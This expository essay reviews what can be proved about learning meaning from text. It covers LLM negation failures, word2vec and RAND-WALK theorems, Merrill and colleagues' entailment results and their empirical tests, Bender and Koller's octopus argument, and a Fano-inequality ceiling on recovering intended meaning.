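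Of GPT-4o's 41 errors with two quantifiers, 36 involved "no" applied to an empty set. In one scene without squares, for example, it had to find every diamond "connected to no square connected to at least two diamonds". All the diamonds qualify, since there are no squares. GPT-4o correctly noted that no diamond could be connected to a square, but then concluded that no diamond met the description. A person might hesitate over such a case too, but a program that follows the rule X ∩ Y = ∅ can't get it wrong. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores don't show how accurate current models are.

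Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built about 105,000 pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". They measured how often a model that got the first question right gave the same answer to the second. Averaged over the question sets, GPT-5.6 Luna did this in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. Six smaller open models ranged from 37% to 71%.

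Those numbers are startling, but the strangeness of the questions may partly explain them. A person asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" might assume the "not" was a mistake and answer "Madrid". This is probably not the whole explanation, because one of the sets consists of more natural prompts, unfinished sentences such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not". On that set, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer 56% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 49% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna also judged the answers, though it agreed with a majority of three human annotators on 98% of the repetition decisions they checked.

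Yoon and colleagues also looked inside four of the open models. In the formal rules, "not" removes a set exactly and leaves everything else. In these models, "not" weakened the retrieval of the original answer and strengthened a default alternative of the same type, such as Paris for capitals. If the original answer had strong enough support, the models still gave it, and they repeated it more often when they were more confident. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, similarly found that two small models had a working mechanism for negation alongside a shortcut that bypassed it. Further training by Yoon and colleagues helped a good deal, raising one model's rate of changed answers from 47% to 85% on kinds of question that the training hadn't included.

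Some inferences with words like "probably" look valid but aren't. If it will probably rain and the train will probably be late, it doesn't follow that both will probably happen, because two independent events with a chance of 0.6 each have a joint chance of only 0.36. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on 14,320 yes-or-no questions about such inferences. They measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where "yes" was right and questions where "no" was right, and used the lower of the two as its score, so a model that always said yes would score zero. Only 9 of the 29 models beat chance.

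Rewording a question without changing its logic changed accuracy by up to 64 percentage points. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that English usage may explain some of this, since "Is it not correct that...?" invites a yes. They also tested mostly open-weight models and only a few leading commercial ones. Still, many of the models' answers depended on how the question was phrased, which has no bearing on whether an inference is valid.

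### Joining the two approaches

Since each approach lacks what the other has, several researchers have tried to combine them. Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark (2010), in *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning*, keep word vectors but let the grammar decide how to combine them. Nouns are vectors, and a transitive verb is a table of numbers that turns two nouns into a sentence. In the simplest case, where the meaning of a sentence is a single number s, the calculation is

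s = Σᵢ Σₖ aᵢ Vᵢₖ bₖ

where a is the subject, b the object and V the verb's table. Let *nurse* be (1, 0) and *doctor* be (0, 1), and let the table for *called* have a 1 in row 1, column 2 and zeros elsewhere. "The nurse called the doctor" then scores 1 and "The doctor called the nurse" scores 0. Adding up word vectors would give the two sentences identical results.

Coecke and colleagues proved that the grammar and the vector spaces share an algebraic structure, so each grammatical analysis of a sentence determines one calculation of this kind. With suitable tables, the method can reproduce truth values, and "not" becomes a table that swaps true and false. But the theorem holds for any numbers in the tables, including wrong ones, and the numbers have to come from data. If nouns have 300 dimensions, each transitive verb needs 90,000 numbers in the simplest case, and 27 million if sentences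 also have 300 dimensions. A text collection may contain only a few examples of a rare verb.

Clarke assumes that context determines meaning and represents any string of words as a vector of the contexts it occurs in. From this he proves that the vectors form an algebra, in which one can multiply vectors as well as add them. The vectors also have an ordering, in which one lies below another if none of its entries is larger than the corresponding entry of the other. Clarke interprets this ordering as entailment, which has a direction, unlike cosine similarity.

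The weak point is interpreting the ordering as entailment. In the invented counts for *oculist* (6, 4, 0) and *eye-doctor* (12, 7, 1), every entry for *oculist* is smaller, so the ordering makes *oculist* entail *eye-doctor* but not the reverse. The two words mean the same thing, and the asymmetry arises only because *eye-doctor* is more common. Clarke doesn't offer the framework as a recipe for building vectors, and different methods can satisfy it. A more promising use is to attach weights to logical formulas. A system could give the first reading of the nurse's note a weight of 0.3 and the second 0.7. It could then prove what follows from each reading, but the weights would still be estimates.

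Guy Emerson's functional distributional semantics, which he began developing with Ann Copestake in 2016, represents each word as a function instead of a vector. The function takes an individual and returns the probability that the word is true of it. Emerson extended the approach to quantifiers using conditional probabilities, so "Every penguin is a bird" corresponds to a probability of 1 that something is a bird, given that it is a penguin. The laws of probability guarantee what follows from such statements. However, the model learns its functions from grammatically analysed text, not from observing actual penguins, so the individuals exist only within the model.

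However, probabilities close to 1 don't behave like "every". Every penguin is a bird, and nearly every bird can fly, but no penguin can. If a model estimates both steps of an inference at 0.99, the probability of the conclusion can still be as low as zero, because the cases picked out by the first step may be the rare exceptions to the second. Ruling this out requires knowing more about how the exceptions are distributed.

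### Does meaning shift whenever the corpus changes?

An older philosophical objection to distributional meaning, called the instability objection, also applies to these hybrids. If a word's meaning depends on its relations to all other words, then a change anywhere in the language changes every meaning. Since no two people have read the same texts, no two would mean the same thing by any word, and communication would be impossible.

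Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, argue that a word's position relative to other words matters, not its exact coordinates. They tested this by building word vectors from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words, and then adding a Hemingway story of just under 1,500 words. The cosine between *know* and *understand* rose from 0.95231 to 0.95284, and *know* kept the same nine nearest neighbours in the same order. *Glass*, which Stein uses only twice, was near *chandeliers* and *prisms* before the addition and near *saucer* and *waiter* after it, because Hemingway's story takes place in a café.

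A larger test gave similar results. Adding a philosophy encyclopedia of 21 million words to 143 million words of Wikipedia only swapped the last two of the ten nearest neighbours of *can*. The neighbours of *atomism*, which occurs 9 times in the Wikipedia sample and 662 times in the encyclopedia, changed noticeably. Grindrod and colleagues regard this sensitivity as an advantage, because a theory of meaning should reflect differences in how people use a word. They also accept that their approach doesn't specify how similar two meanings must be for communication to succeed, and suggest that success may come in degrees.

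This is a convincing reply to the claim that distributional meanings are too unstable for people to communicate. It's less reassuring for a hospital, where the name of a rarely prescribed drug is likely to behave more like *atomism* than like *can*. Stable meanings can also be inaccurate, since *hot* and *cold* can remain close neighbours however much text one adds. The proof about Ada, by contrast, remains valid however the corpus changes. But its assignment of words to sets needs updating when people's usage changes, and the logic can't detect when that has happened.

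## Which links between distribution and meaning have been proved?

The proof about Ada starts from rules that give sentences their meanings. Since 2014 researchers have also proved several theorems by starting from text and deriving what a program must learn if it fits that text as well as possible. The assumptions matter as much as the conclusions, because the link to meaning usually depends on an assumption about how people write.

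### Word2vec

Word2vec, a program that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released in 2013, learns word vectors by telling real pairs of neighbouring words from fake ones. In its best-known version, skip-gram with negative sampling, every word has a vector w and every context word has a separate vector c. For each real pair in the text, the program makes k fake pairs by keeping the word and drawing a context at random, with frequent contexts more likely to come up. It estimates the probability that a pair is real as

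σ(w · c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·c))

and adjusts the vectors to raise this number for real pairs and lower it for fake ones.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which vectors do this best. They assume that the vectors are long enough for each product w · c to take any value without disturbing the others, so that one can solve for each product separately. Suppose the text contains N pairs, of which n(w) involve the word, n(c) involve the context and n(w, c) involve both. If x stands for w · c, the part of the training score that depends on x is

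n(w, c) ln σ(x) + k [n(w) n(c) / N] ln σ(−x)

The first term comes from the real pairs and the second from the fake pairs that the program can expect to draw. The score is highest where its slope is zero, which means

n(w, c) σ(−x) = k [n(w) n(c) / N] σ(x)

Since σ(x) / σ(−x) = eˣ, rearranging and taking logarithms gives

w · c = ln [n(w, c) N / (n(w) n(c))] − ln k = PMI(w, c) − ln k

PMI is pointwise mutual information. The reweighting scheme for *hot* and *cold* also used it, but here the logarithm is natural and negative values are kept.

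Suppose a text has 10,000 pairs, in which a word occurs 100 times, a context occurs 200 times, and the two occur together 20 times. Chance alone would predict 100 × 200 / 10,000 = 2 joint occurrences. The actual count is ten times that, so their PMI is ln 10. With k = 5, the best value of w · c is ln 10 − ln 5, or about 0.69. Counting the training examples gives the same result. The pair appears 20 times as a real pair and about 5 × 2 = 10 times as a fake one, so the best estimate of the probability that it is real is 20/30, which matches σ(0.69).

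Real training doesn't reach this optimum. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia with k = 5. Its score was 39% away from the best possible score when the vectors had 100 dimensions, and 7% away when they had 1,000. Many word pairs also never occur together in a text, so their PMI is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity, which no product of finite vectors can equal.

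A more basic limit is that the theorem covers only counts. It applies just as exactly to the antonyms *hot* and *cold* as to the synonyms *oculist* and *eye-doctor*, and its proof doesn't use the meaning of any word. The theorem also concerns the product of a word vector and a context vector, while a similarity score compares two word vectors. Levy and Goldberg write that they know of no formal proof that word2vec gives the vectors of similar words a high product.

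The formula for the optimum isn't enough for that proof, because it doesn't determine the cosines between words. Doubling the first number in every word vector and halving the first number in every context vector leaves every product w · c unchanged, so the new vectors do equally well on word2vec's training objective. But the word vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0, become (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine is 0.6.

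The theorem implies that if two words have the same PMI with every context, they get the same vector at the optimum, provided the context vectors span the embedding space. This is a precise version of Harris's idea about *oculist* and *eye-doctor*, but it covers only words with identical distributions. The theorem does not show that such words also have the same meaning, so that claim still rests on the distributional hypothesis.

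Getting closer to the optimum doesn't reliably improve performance on language tests either. Levy and Goldberg also built vectors directly from the counts that came within 0.00004% of the best possible score. On the WordSim353 similarity ratings, these vectors did slightly better than word2vec, with a correlation of 0.67 compared with 0.64. But on grammatical analogies such as "*good* is to *best* as *smart* is to what?", their accuracy was 47%, compared with 62% for word2vec.

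### A model of how people write

The result about word2vec's optimum holds however the text was produced. *RAND-WALK* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015) offers an explanation for why short vectors, of around 300 numbers, also fit PMI reasonably well, but the explanation requires an assumption about how text is produced.

In their model, a writer's topic at each moment is a vector c of d numbers. The topic drifts slowly, by small random steps, and at each step the writer produces a word w with probability

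p(w | c) = exp(c · v_w) / Z_c

where v_w is a fixed vector belonging to the word and Z_c is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Arora and colleagues also assume that the word vectors point in all directions about equally. From this they prove that Z_c is nearly the same number Z for almost every topic, which makes the rest of the calculation possible.

Two neighbouring words share almost the same topic, so the probability of seeing both is close to the average of exp((v_w + v_w′) · c) / Z² over all topics. For a topic chosen evenly from all directions, the product in the exponent behaves like a draw from a bell curve with variance ‖v_w + v_w′‖² / d. The average of the exponential of such a draw has a known formula, which gives

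ln p(w, w′) ≈ ‖v_w + v_w′‖² / 2d − 2 ln Z

ln p(w) ≈ ‖v_w‖² / 2d − ln Z

Subtracting the second expression for each word from the first cancels Z and the separate lengths, and leaves

PMI(w, w′) ≈ v_w · v_w′ / d

This result covers short vectors and relates two word vectors, whereas word2vec's theorem relates a word to a context. It is less exact, and Arora and colleagues warn that the error in the last formula can be as large as the quantity it describes. When they fitted vectors to 3 billion words of Wikipedia, the typical error was 17% for PMI and 5% for the formula for pairs.

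They also use the model to explain why the vector for *king* minus *man* plus *woman* lands near *queen*. They prove that the errors largely cancel when there are many more words than dimensions, which multiplies them by roughly √(d/n) for n words and d dimensions. With 300 dimensions and the 68,430 words in their Wikipedia vocabulary, that is about 0.07. The reduction matters because the best answer usually beats the second best by less than the original 17% error. But they assume that the relation produces a consistent pattern in the text. For instance, *he* has to be more common near *king* than near *queen* by about the same ratio as it is near *man* compared with *woman*. The theorem doesn't cover relations of meaning that produce no such pattern.

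Some predictions of the model of writing hold up well. Across 1,000 random topics, Z_c mostly stayed within 10% of its average, and the squared length of a word's vector correlated with the logarithm of its frequency at 0.75. Arora and colleagues obtained the vectors by fitting their own formula, which accounts for part of this agreement, but Z_c was also steady for vectors trained by other methods.

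The model of Arora and colleagues is a very crude description of writing. Its topic barely changes over five words, so it gives "Hold the warfarin until Thursday" nearly the same probability as the same words in any other order. It also implies that words with similar vectors often appear near each other, which is true of *hot* and *cold* but less obviously true of *oculist* and *eye-doctor*, since a writer normally uses only one of them. Arora and colleagues suspect that very frequent words such as *the* don't fit the model. The same is probably true of *not*, where the poor fit matters much more.

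These proofs start from an assumption about what meaning is. Arora and colleagues assume that word meanings are "ground truth" vectors that the experimenter is trying to recover, and their theorem relates those vectors to word counts. Clarke's algebra rests on a similar premise. If the premise is right, counting words is a sound way to recover meanings. Someone can accept the whole proof and still doubt the premise, because the proof assumes it.

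### Hidden concepts and the next token

Language models don't store one fixed vector per word, so theorems about them take a different form. Nearly all of these models share the same last step. The model turns the context x into a list of numbers f(x), has another list g(y) for each possible next token y, and makes the probability of y proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). An identifiability theorem is a result about how far the model's predictions determine these internal numbers.

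Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, proved a theorem linking next-token prediction to concepts. They treat concepts as hidden variables, each with a limited set of values that people could name, and assume that these variables generate both the context and the next token. Under some further conditions, they show that a model that has learned to predict the next token represents a context, approximately, by the logarithms of the probabilities of the concepts given that context. The result holds up to an invertible linear transformation, which means that the representation may mix these logarithms together, but a suitable table of weights could undo the mixing.

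A simple invented case shows why prediction can force a model to represent a concept. Suppose a doctor's note expresses one of two intentions, to withhold a drug or to give it. The next entry in the record is "omitted" only if the intention was to withhold, and "given" only if it was to give. For a perfect predictor,

f(x) · [g(omitted) − g(given)] = ln [p(withhold | x) / p(give | x)] + a constant

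The left side is a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, and the right side is the log odds of the concept. So f(x) must encode the odds of withholding, whether or not the model's designers intended it to. Most real tokens are compatible with several concepts, so this step is inexact and the general theorem is approximate.

This is the most encouraging result so far for deriving meaning from text, because it goes beyond pairs of words and applies to the way current models are built. But the theorem assumes perfect prediction and a varied enough set of next tokens to determine the numbers. A concept that never affected the next token could not be recovered. The linear transformation also raises doubts about cosines again, because two models with identical predictions can differ in which contexts they place close together.

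A model can also represent the odds of a concept correctly without identifying what the doctor meant. If notes worded a certain way mean "withhold" nine times in ten, an ideal model represents odds of nine to one. It has then learned everything the text contains, but acting on the likelier reading would still be wrong for one patient in ten.

Nobody can check directly whether real text satisfies the main assumption, because the concepts are hidden by definition. People's intentions do affect what they write, but it is much less clear that a fixed list of separate concepts generates everything they write.

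### Entailment from a perfect language model

*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves the result closest to what the anaesthetist needs. It defines a sentence's meaning independently of text, as the set of situations in which the sentence is true. It then shows that, under certain assumptions about speakers, the probabilities of texts reveal which sentences entail which.

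Their first theorem uses a very simple speaker, who picks at random, with equal chances, from all the sentences that are true in the situation. Write p(xy) for the probability that a text begins with x followed by y. Then

x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx)

For example, suppose three situations are equally likely: nobody has eaten, only Ben has eaten, and Ada has eaten. In the first, the speaker can say x ("No patient has eaten"), say y ("Ada has not eaten") or stop. In the second, the speaker can say y or stop, and in the third, only stop. The text xy can arise only in the first situation, so p(xy) = 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27. The text xx has the same probability, so x entails y.

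In the other direction, p(yx) is also 1/27, but yy can arise in the first two situations, so p(yy) = 1/3 × (1/9 + 1/4), or about 0.12. The two probabilities differ, so y does not entail x. The test can therefore distinguish the direction of entailment, which cosine similarity can't do because it is symmetric.

In the proof, p(xx) is the sum of a positive amount for each situation where x is true, and p(xy) is the sum of the same amounts over only those situations where y is also true. The two sums can be equal only if y is true in every situation where x is true.

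No one talks like this speaker, and the second theorem uses a more lifelike one. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation try to be truthful and informative without saying more than they need to. Merrill and colleagues turn this into a formula in which a speaker who has said x says y next with a probability proportional to

exp(α × information that y adds − cost of saying y)

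where α sets how much the speaker cares about being informative. With $ for the end of the text, they prove that for such speakers

x entails y if and only if p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The right side compares how likely speakers are to repeat y with how likely they are to stop after it. Repeating y adds no information, so this ratio depends only on the effort of saying y. If x entails y, saying y after x adds no information either, so the two sides are equal. Suppose speakers are 50 times as likely to stop after "Ada has not eaten" as to repeat it. If they are also 50 times as likely to stop after "No patient has eaten" as to add "Ada has not eaten", then "No patient has eaten" entails "Ada has not eaten".

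This theorem shows that text can, in principle, carry information about truth conditions. Its assumption about speakers connects text to situations, and the probabilities still reflect that connection when the situations can't be observed. This goes well beyond the results about word vectors. It doesn't establish the strong version of the distributional hypothesis, because meaning in the proof is a set of situations, and distribution is evidence for inferring how those sets are related.

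The "if and only if" later turned out to be too strong. According to an erratum described in the 2024 follow-up, the equation can also hold when y nearly contradicts x. The equation compares averages over situations. An entailed sentence adds no information in any of them, but a near-contradiction adds a lot in the few situations where both sentences are true and is false in all the others, and these effects can cancel out. Merrill and colleagues describe such false positives as a problem for rare pairs of sentences. Even so, the exception is awkward for a safety check, because a sentence that is almost certainly false given x can pass as one that must be true.

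### How much text would it take?

The theorem assumes exact probabilities, but a real program has to estimate them from a limited amount of text. Merrill and colleagues estimate that doing this by counting takes about 10¹⁰ training sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the size of the training data for the 2020 model GPT-3, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. Under their assumptions, each extra word multiplies the requirement by 21, so a thousand times as much text would allow for sentences only about two words longer.

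A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence that isn't in its training data, so it might do better than counting. But the equation depends on p(yy), the probability that someone says the same thing twice in a row, which people seldom do. Because such repetition is rare, a bad estimate of p(yy) barely increases the model's training loss. Low average error therefore doesn't guarantee that the equation will work, and Merrill and colleagues guessed in 2022 that it wouldn't work on the models of the time.

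The test worked to some extent in a miniature language with three possible situations and seven utterances, using artificial texts from speakers who obeyed the formula exactly. Entailed pairs scored closer to the predicted value on average than other pairs did, and more training text helped. The experiment confirms the mathematics under conditions that match its assumptions, but it gives little idea of what would happen with English.

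Merrill and colleagues also prove a more general theorem that drops the assumption about Grice. Any relation of meaning can be recovered from text probabilities, as long as different meanings always change the probability of at least one text. This condition seems plausible, since most people would accept that what sentences mean affects what people say. However, the proof shows only that some rule connects text probabilities to entailments. It gives no method for finding the rule, which may be impossible to compute. The converse of the theorem also holds, so if two sets of meanings would produce exactly the same text, they can't be told apart from text alone. The known impossibility results rely on such cases.

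### The test on real models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the equation on real language models and natural sentences. They took logarithms to turn it into a score:

E(x, y) = ln p(xy) − ln p(x$) − ln p(yy) + ln p(y$)

In theory, E is 0 when x entails y and higher when it doesn't. The evaluation computed E with models ranging from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, on four general collections of human-labelled sentence pairs. It measured how well ranking the pairs by E separated the entailed ones from the rest, which requires no cut-off.

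The score separated the two groups better than chance on all four collections, and better than a comparison based on sentence length. The separation was generally better with models that predicted text better. But entailed pairs scored higher than the others, whereas the theory predicts lower scores. Leaving out contradictions made little difference.

Merrill and colleagues also fitted a small statistical model to find weights for the four probabilities, and the weights on the terms involving x were again reversed. The terms involving yy received less weight, perhaps because language models tend to copy recent text and so overestimate the probability of repetition.

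The most likely explanation is that people are much more redundant than the theory predicts. Merrill and colleagues took runs of six sentences from books, news, reviews and other sources, and looked for runs in which the first five sentences already entailed the sixth. Two programs had to agree on each case, and a person then checked it. The proportion ranged from 0.24% on Wikipedia to 1.88% in one collection of news. By a cautious estimate, speakers who avoid redundancy would produce such a sentence at most about 0.005% of the time (e⁻¹⁰), so real writers did it roughly 50 to 400 times as often.

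About 44% of the redundant sentences were repetitions. For example, one reviewer complained of finding a lemon in a beer, then added that it was a lemon and not an orange. About 36% were summaries or conclusions, such as the verdict at the end of a long complaint about oysters. A doctor has good reason to write this kind of redundant sentence in a hospital record, for example when listing three reasons for stopping a drug and then writing that it should be stopped.

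Merrill and colleagues tried two repairs. The first assumes that people repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. If so, stating x several times before y should restore the original direction, because the listener could no longer have missed it. They stated x five times, and the score was still reversed. The second repair assumes that when x explains y, y is easier to say and understand after x. That could produce the reversal, but it is only a sketch, fitted to the result afterwards, and they acknowledge that it should also predict which constructions behave differently. Errors in the models' probability estimates could also be responsible for the reversal.

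The score's direction varies between constructions, which is a serious problem for anyone hoping to use it. It was reversed for passives ("Olivia saw Mia" entails "Mia was seen") and for *all* and *some*, but the original direction worked better for *and* and *or*, and numbers mostly followed it too. A user with a new kind of sentence would have to find out by experiment whether a high score means that the conclusion follows or that it doesn't. The user would then be relying on an empirical correlation with exceptions rather than on the theorem, much like the correlations between cosines and similarity ratings.

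These models are old, and the results do not show how well a current assistant judges entailment when asked directly. Even if it did well, that would not vindicate the theorem. Merrill and colleagues note that the theory may apply less well to post-trained models, because post-training changes the probabilities the equation relies on.

### What the proofs assume

Every proof with a conclusion about meaning has a premise that already links meaning to text, so how much the proof establishes about English depends on how well that premise describes real writers.

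| Result | What the proof assumes | Does real text meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Levy and Goldberg: word2vec's products equal PMI − ln k | Vectors long enough for every product to vary freely; training reaches the optimum; every pair occurs | Not fully. Many pairs never occur, and trained vectors missed the best score by 7% or more with k = 5 |
| Arora and colleagues: products of short word vectors approximate PMI | Slowly drifting topics produce the words; word vectors point evenly in all directions; those vectors are the words' meanings | In part. Some statistical predictions hold, but the model ignores word order, and the link to meaning is a premise |
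| Liu and colleagues: next-token prediction recovers hidden concepts, approximately and up to a linear transformation | A limited set of concepts generates the text; next tokens are varied enough; prediction is perfect | Unknown for the concepts, which nobody can observe. No real model predicts perfectly |
| Merrill and colleagues (2022), first theorem: entailment from p(xy) = p(xx) | Speakers choose evenly among all true sentences; probabilities are exact | No |
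| Merrill and colleagues (2022), second theorem: entailment from a ratio of probabilities | Speakers are informative and avoid redundancy; near-contradictions are rare; probabilities are exact | No. Writers are redundant far more often than the theory allows, and on general English the score ran in the opposite direction |
| Merrill and colleagues (2022), general theorem: some rule recovers any relation of meaning | Different meanings always change the probability of some text | Plausible in many cases, but the proof supplies no rule to use |

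## What cannot be learned about meaning from text alone?

Text alone isn't enough to distinguish two sets of meanings that would lead people to write the same things, but researchers disagree about how much of ordinary meaning can't be learned from text for this reason. Critics of language models think a great deal of it can't, because words are about things outside the text. They argue, most famously through a thought experiment rather than a proof, that a learner needs grounding, a connection between expressions and the things, situations or intentions they are about.

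### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and able to talk only by telegraph. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the undersea cable. It never sees the islands, but it eventually learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers A itself. It can handle small talk. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can still pass for B by replying "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say such things. But when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer.

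Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between linguistic forms and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to convey or bring about. On their account, understanding an expression means retrieving the intent behind it. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning, because intents are usually about something other than language.

The octopus story supports two claims. The first is that the octopus couldn't pick a coconut out of a pile of objects, however well it used the word. This is hard to dispute, because the octopus knows only how the word relates to other words. The second is that it would eventually give itself away in conversation. Bender and Koller argue that people constantly form new intents, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But this assumes that a good predictor can only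 memorise, which is an empirical claim.

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, responded to the bear problem with "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chat assistants handle questions like this sensibly, which counts against the second claim. This evidence is not conclusive, because the argument concerns systems trained only to predict text, and these assistants have also had post-training and often learn from images.

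In a second thought experiment, a model trained on all the code on the website GitHub written in the programming language Java, but never shown what any program does, is asked to run one. Bender and Koller think it would fail because the code doesn't include instructions for executing it. Colleagues objected that published code contains unit tests, short checks such as "assert x == 3" that specify what a piece of code should produce. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could work out the meaning of Java from such tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to interpret them. They count this as partial grounding.

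### What assertions can and can't teach

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the argument about unit tests. It gives the learner an assertion oracle, a hypothetical function that takes two expressions and a context and returns whether the expressions have the same value in that context. The oracle is meant to provide more information than text does. Programmers and most speakers usually assert things that are true, so a large enough body of text should contain some of the oracle's information, but never all of it.

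To emulate the language, the learner must build a representation of each expression, and it may ask the oracle any finite number of questions while doing so. A separate procedure with no access to the oracle must then decide, from two representations and a context, whether the expressions have the same value in that context, and it must be right every time.

Whether this is possible depends on a property called strong transparency. A language is strongly transparent if each expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. Simple arithmetic qualifies, since 2+6 is 8 wherever it appears. Merrill and colleagues prove that emulation always works for such languages. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether each has the same value as the expression, and uses the position of the first match. If the first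 match for 2+6 is the string "8", the first match for 3+5 is also "8", so the two get the same representation.

Even here, the learner finds out only which expressions are equal. It could correctly group all arithmetic expressions by value without knowing that 8 is the number of arms on an octopus.

English isn't strongly transparent. "It" and "Thursday" refer to different things on different occasions, and so do variables in most programming languages. To show that a lack of strong transparency can make any learner fail, Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages that differ only in a secret number m, which can be infinite. Each program contains an ordinary number n and a test of whether n is less than m. The learner has to represent this test and the constant "True" well enough to tell for which n they have the same value.

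Suppose m is infinite, so the test is always true. The learner asks about various values of n, is told each time that the test is equivalent to "True", and has to stop at some point. Say the largest value it asked about was 1,000. If m had been 1,001, every answer would have been the same, so the learner would have built the same representations. But at n = 1,001, the test is true if m is infinite and false if m is 1,001. The learner must therefore be wrong about at least one of the two languages, and asking more questions only moves the difference to a larger value of n.

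The proof is correct, but it applies narrowly in practice. It requires that n have no upper limit. If n never exceeded a million, about 20 well-chosen questions would find m, each halving the range of possibilities. The proof also requires that the learner cannot ask again, since a single question about n = 1,001 would settle that case. And because emulation allows no errors, a learner that was right about nearly every value people use would still count as failing.

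Merrill and colleagues informally adapt the construction to English, using sentences like "There is a number" followed by a claim that n is less than that number. They say they haven't proved anything about natural languages, though they expect English to be harder than code. In an experimental follow-up, *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), language models became substantially worse at emulating meaning when a language lacked transparency, which fits that expectation.

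### A ceiling on recovering what someone meant

A preprint from August 2026 approaches context-dependence through probability instead of computability. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, ask how often a listener can recover a speaker's intended meaning from an utterance alone. Their model of communication has these variables:

- M is the meaning the speaker intends.
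- C is the context that speaker and listener share, which includes the setting, who they are and what they have already said.
- U is the utterance.
- Z is any representation computed from the utterance, such as the numbers inside a language model that has read it.

Context influences what a speaker wants to say, and the speaker then chooses an utterance that suits both the meaning and the context. A human listener uses the context to decode the utterance, but a system that receives only text has to guess the meaning from that text.

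The theorem measures uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely possibilities leave one bit of uncertainty, four leave two and eight leave three. H(M | U) is the average uncertainty about the meaning that remains once someone knows the utterance, and it splits into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part is the uncertainty that remains for a listener who knows the context, and the second is the uncertainty that knowing the context would remove.

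Suppose that half the doctors who write "Hold the warfarin until Thursday" want the patient to have Thursday's dose and half don't. Software that reads only the note then has one bit of uncertainty about what the doctor meant. If each ward has its own convention, which its doctors and nurses all know, knowing that convention removes the whole bit. If doctors on the same ward differ unpredictably, knowing the ward removes none of it, and the nurse is as uncertain as the software.

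For a finite number n of possible meanings, Cheng and Cotterell prove that the probability p of guessing correctly satisfies

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(n − 1)

Here H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right.

The proof uses a standard result called Fano's inequality. Imagine someone who has the system's guess and wants to know the true meaning. They first need to learn whether the guess is right, which takes H₂(p) bits on average. If it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, they need to learn which of the other n − 1 meanings is correct, and that takes at most log₂(n − 1) bits. So the uncertainty left by the system's representation is at most

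H₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(n − 1)

It also can't be less than H(M | U), because a representation computed from the utterance can't contain more information about the meaning than the utterance does. Combining the two facts and rearranging gives the theorem.

Take nine possible meanings and one bit of remaining uncertainty. Since log₂ 8 = 3, the condition becomes

H₂(p) + 3(1 − p) ≥ 1

At p = 0.86 the left side is 0.58 + 0.42 = 1.00, and at p = 0.87 it is 0.95, so the ceiling is about 86%. A larger model or more training text can't raise it, because neither changes H(M | U).

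The 86% ceiling can be much too high. A system reaches it only if one meaning has a probability of 0.86 and the other eight share the rest equally. If the one bit of uncertainty comes from two equally likely meanings, as with the Thursday dose, nobody can do better than 50%. The exact limit for any utterance is the probability of its most likely meaning. The theorem is useful when someone can estimate the average uncertainty but doesn't know how it is distributed.

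### Testing the ceiling

Cheng and Cotterell first tested the theorem on artificial languages with ten meanings, ten contexts and 15 symbols. Ten of the symbols each have a fixed meaning. The other five work like a cipher with the context as the key, so they give no information about meaning unless the context is known, in which case they determine it fully. Across six languages with different proportions of cipher symbols, small neural networks trained to guess meanings from symbols never exceeded the ceiling.

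They could hardly have done so, since the theorem covers this case exactly. The constructed languages are more useful for showing how loose the ceiling is. When speakers use fixed symbols 60% of the time, the best possible guesser is right in all of those cases and in 10% of the rest, or 64% overall. The theorem's ceiling for that language is about 81%.

The next test used Mandarin, in which speakers often drop a pronoun that the listener can infer. After dinner, someone might ask "have chewing gum?" and mean "do you have chewing gum?" Cheng and Cotterell took 904,996 short utterances from television subtitles, each with exactly one pronoun, spoken or dropped. Speakers dropped it in 20.3% of them. The task was to identify which of 12 pronouns it was from a language model's internal numbers.

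A simple baseline that copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I" was right 85% of the time. Three text-only models and three also trained on images did not do considerably better. Cheng and Cotterell give the ceiling as 93% in one place and 94% in another. The pronoun is visible in 79.7% of the utterances, so a system that scores 85% gets only about a quarter of the dropped pronouns right, while one at the ceiling would get about two thirds or slightly more.

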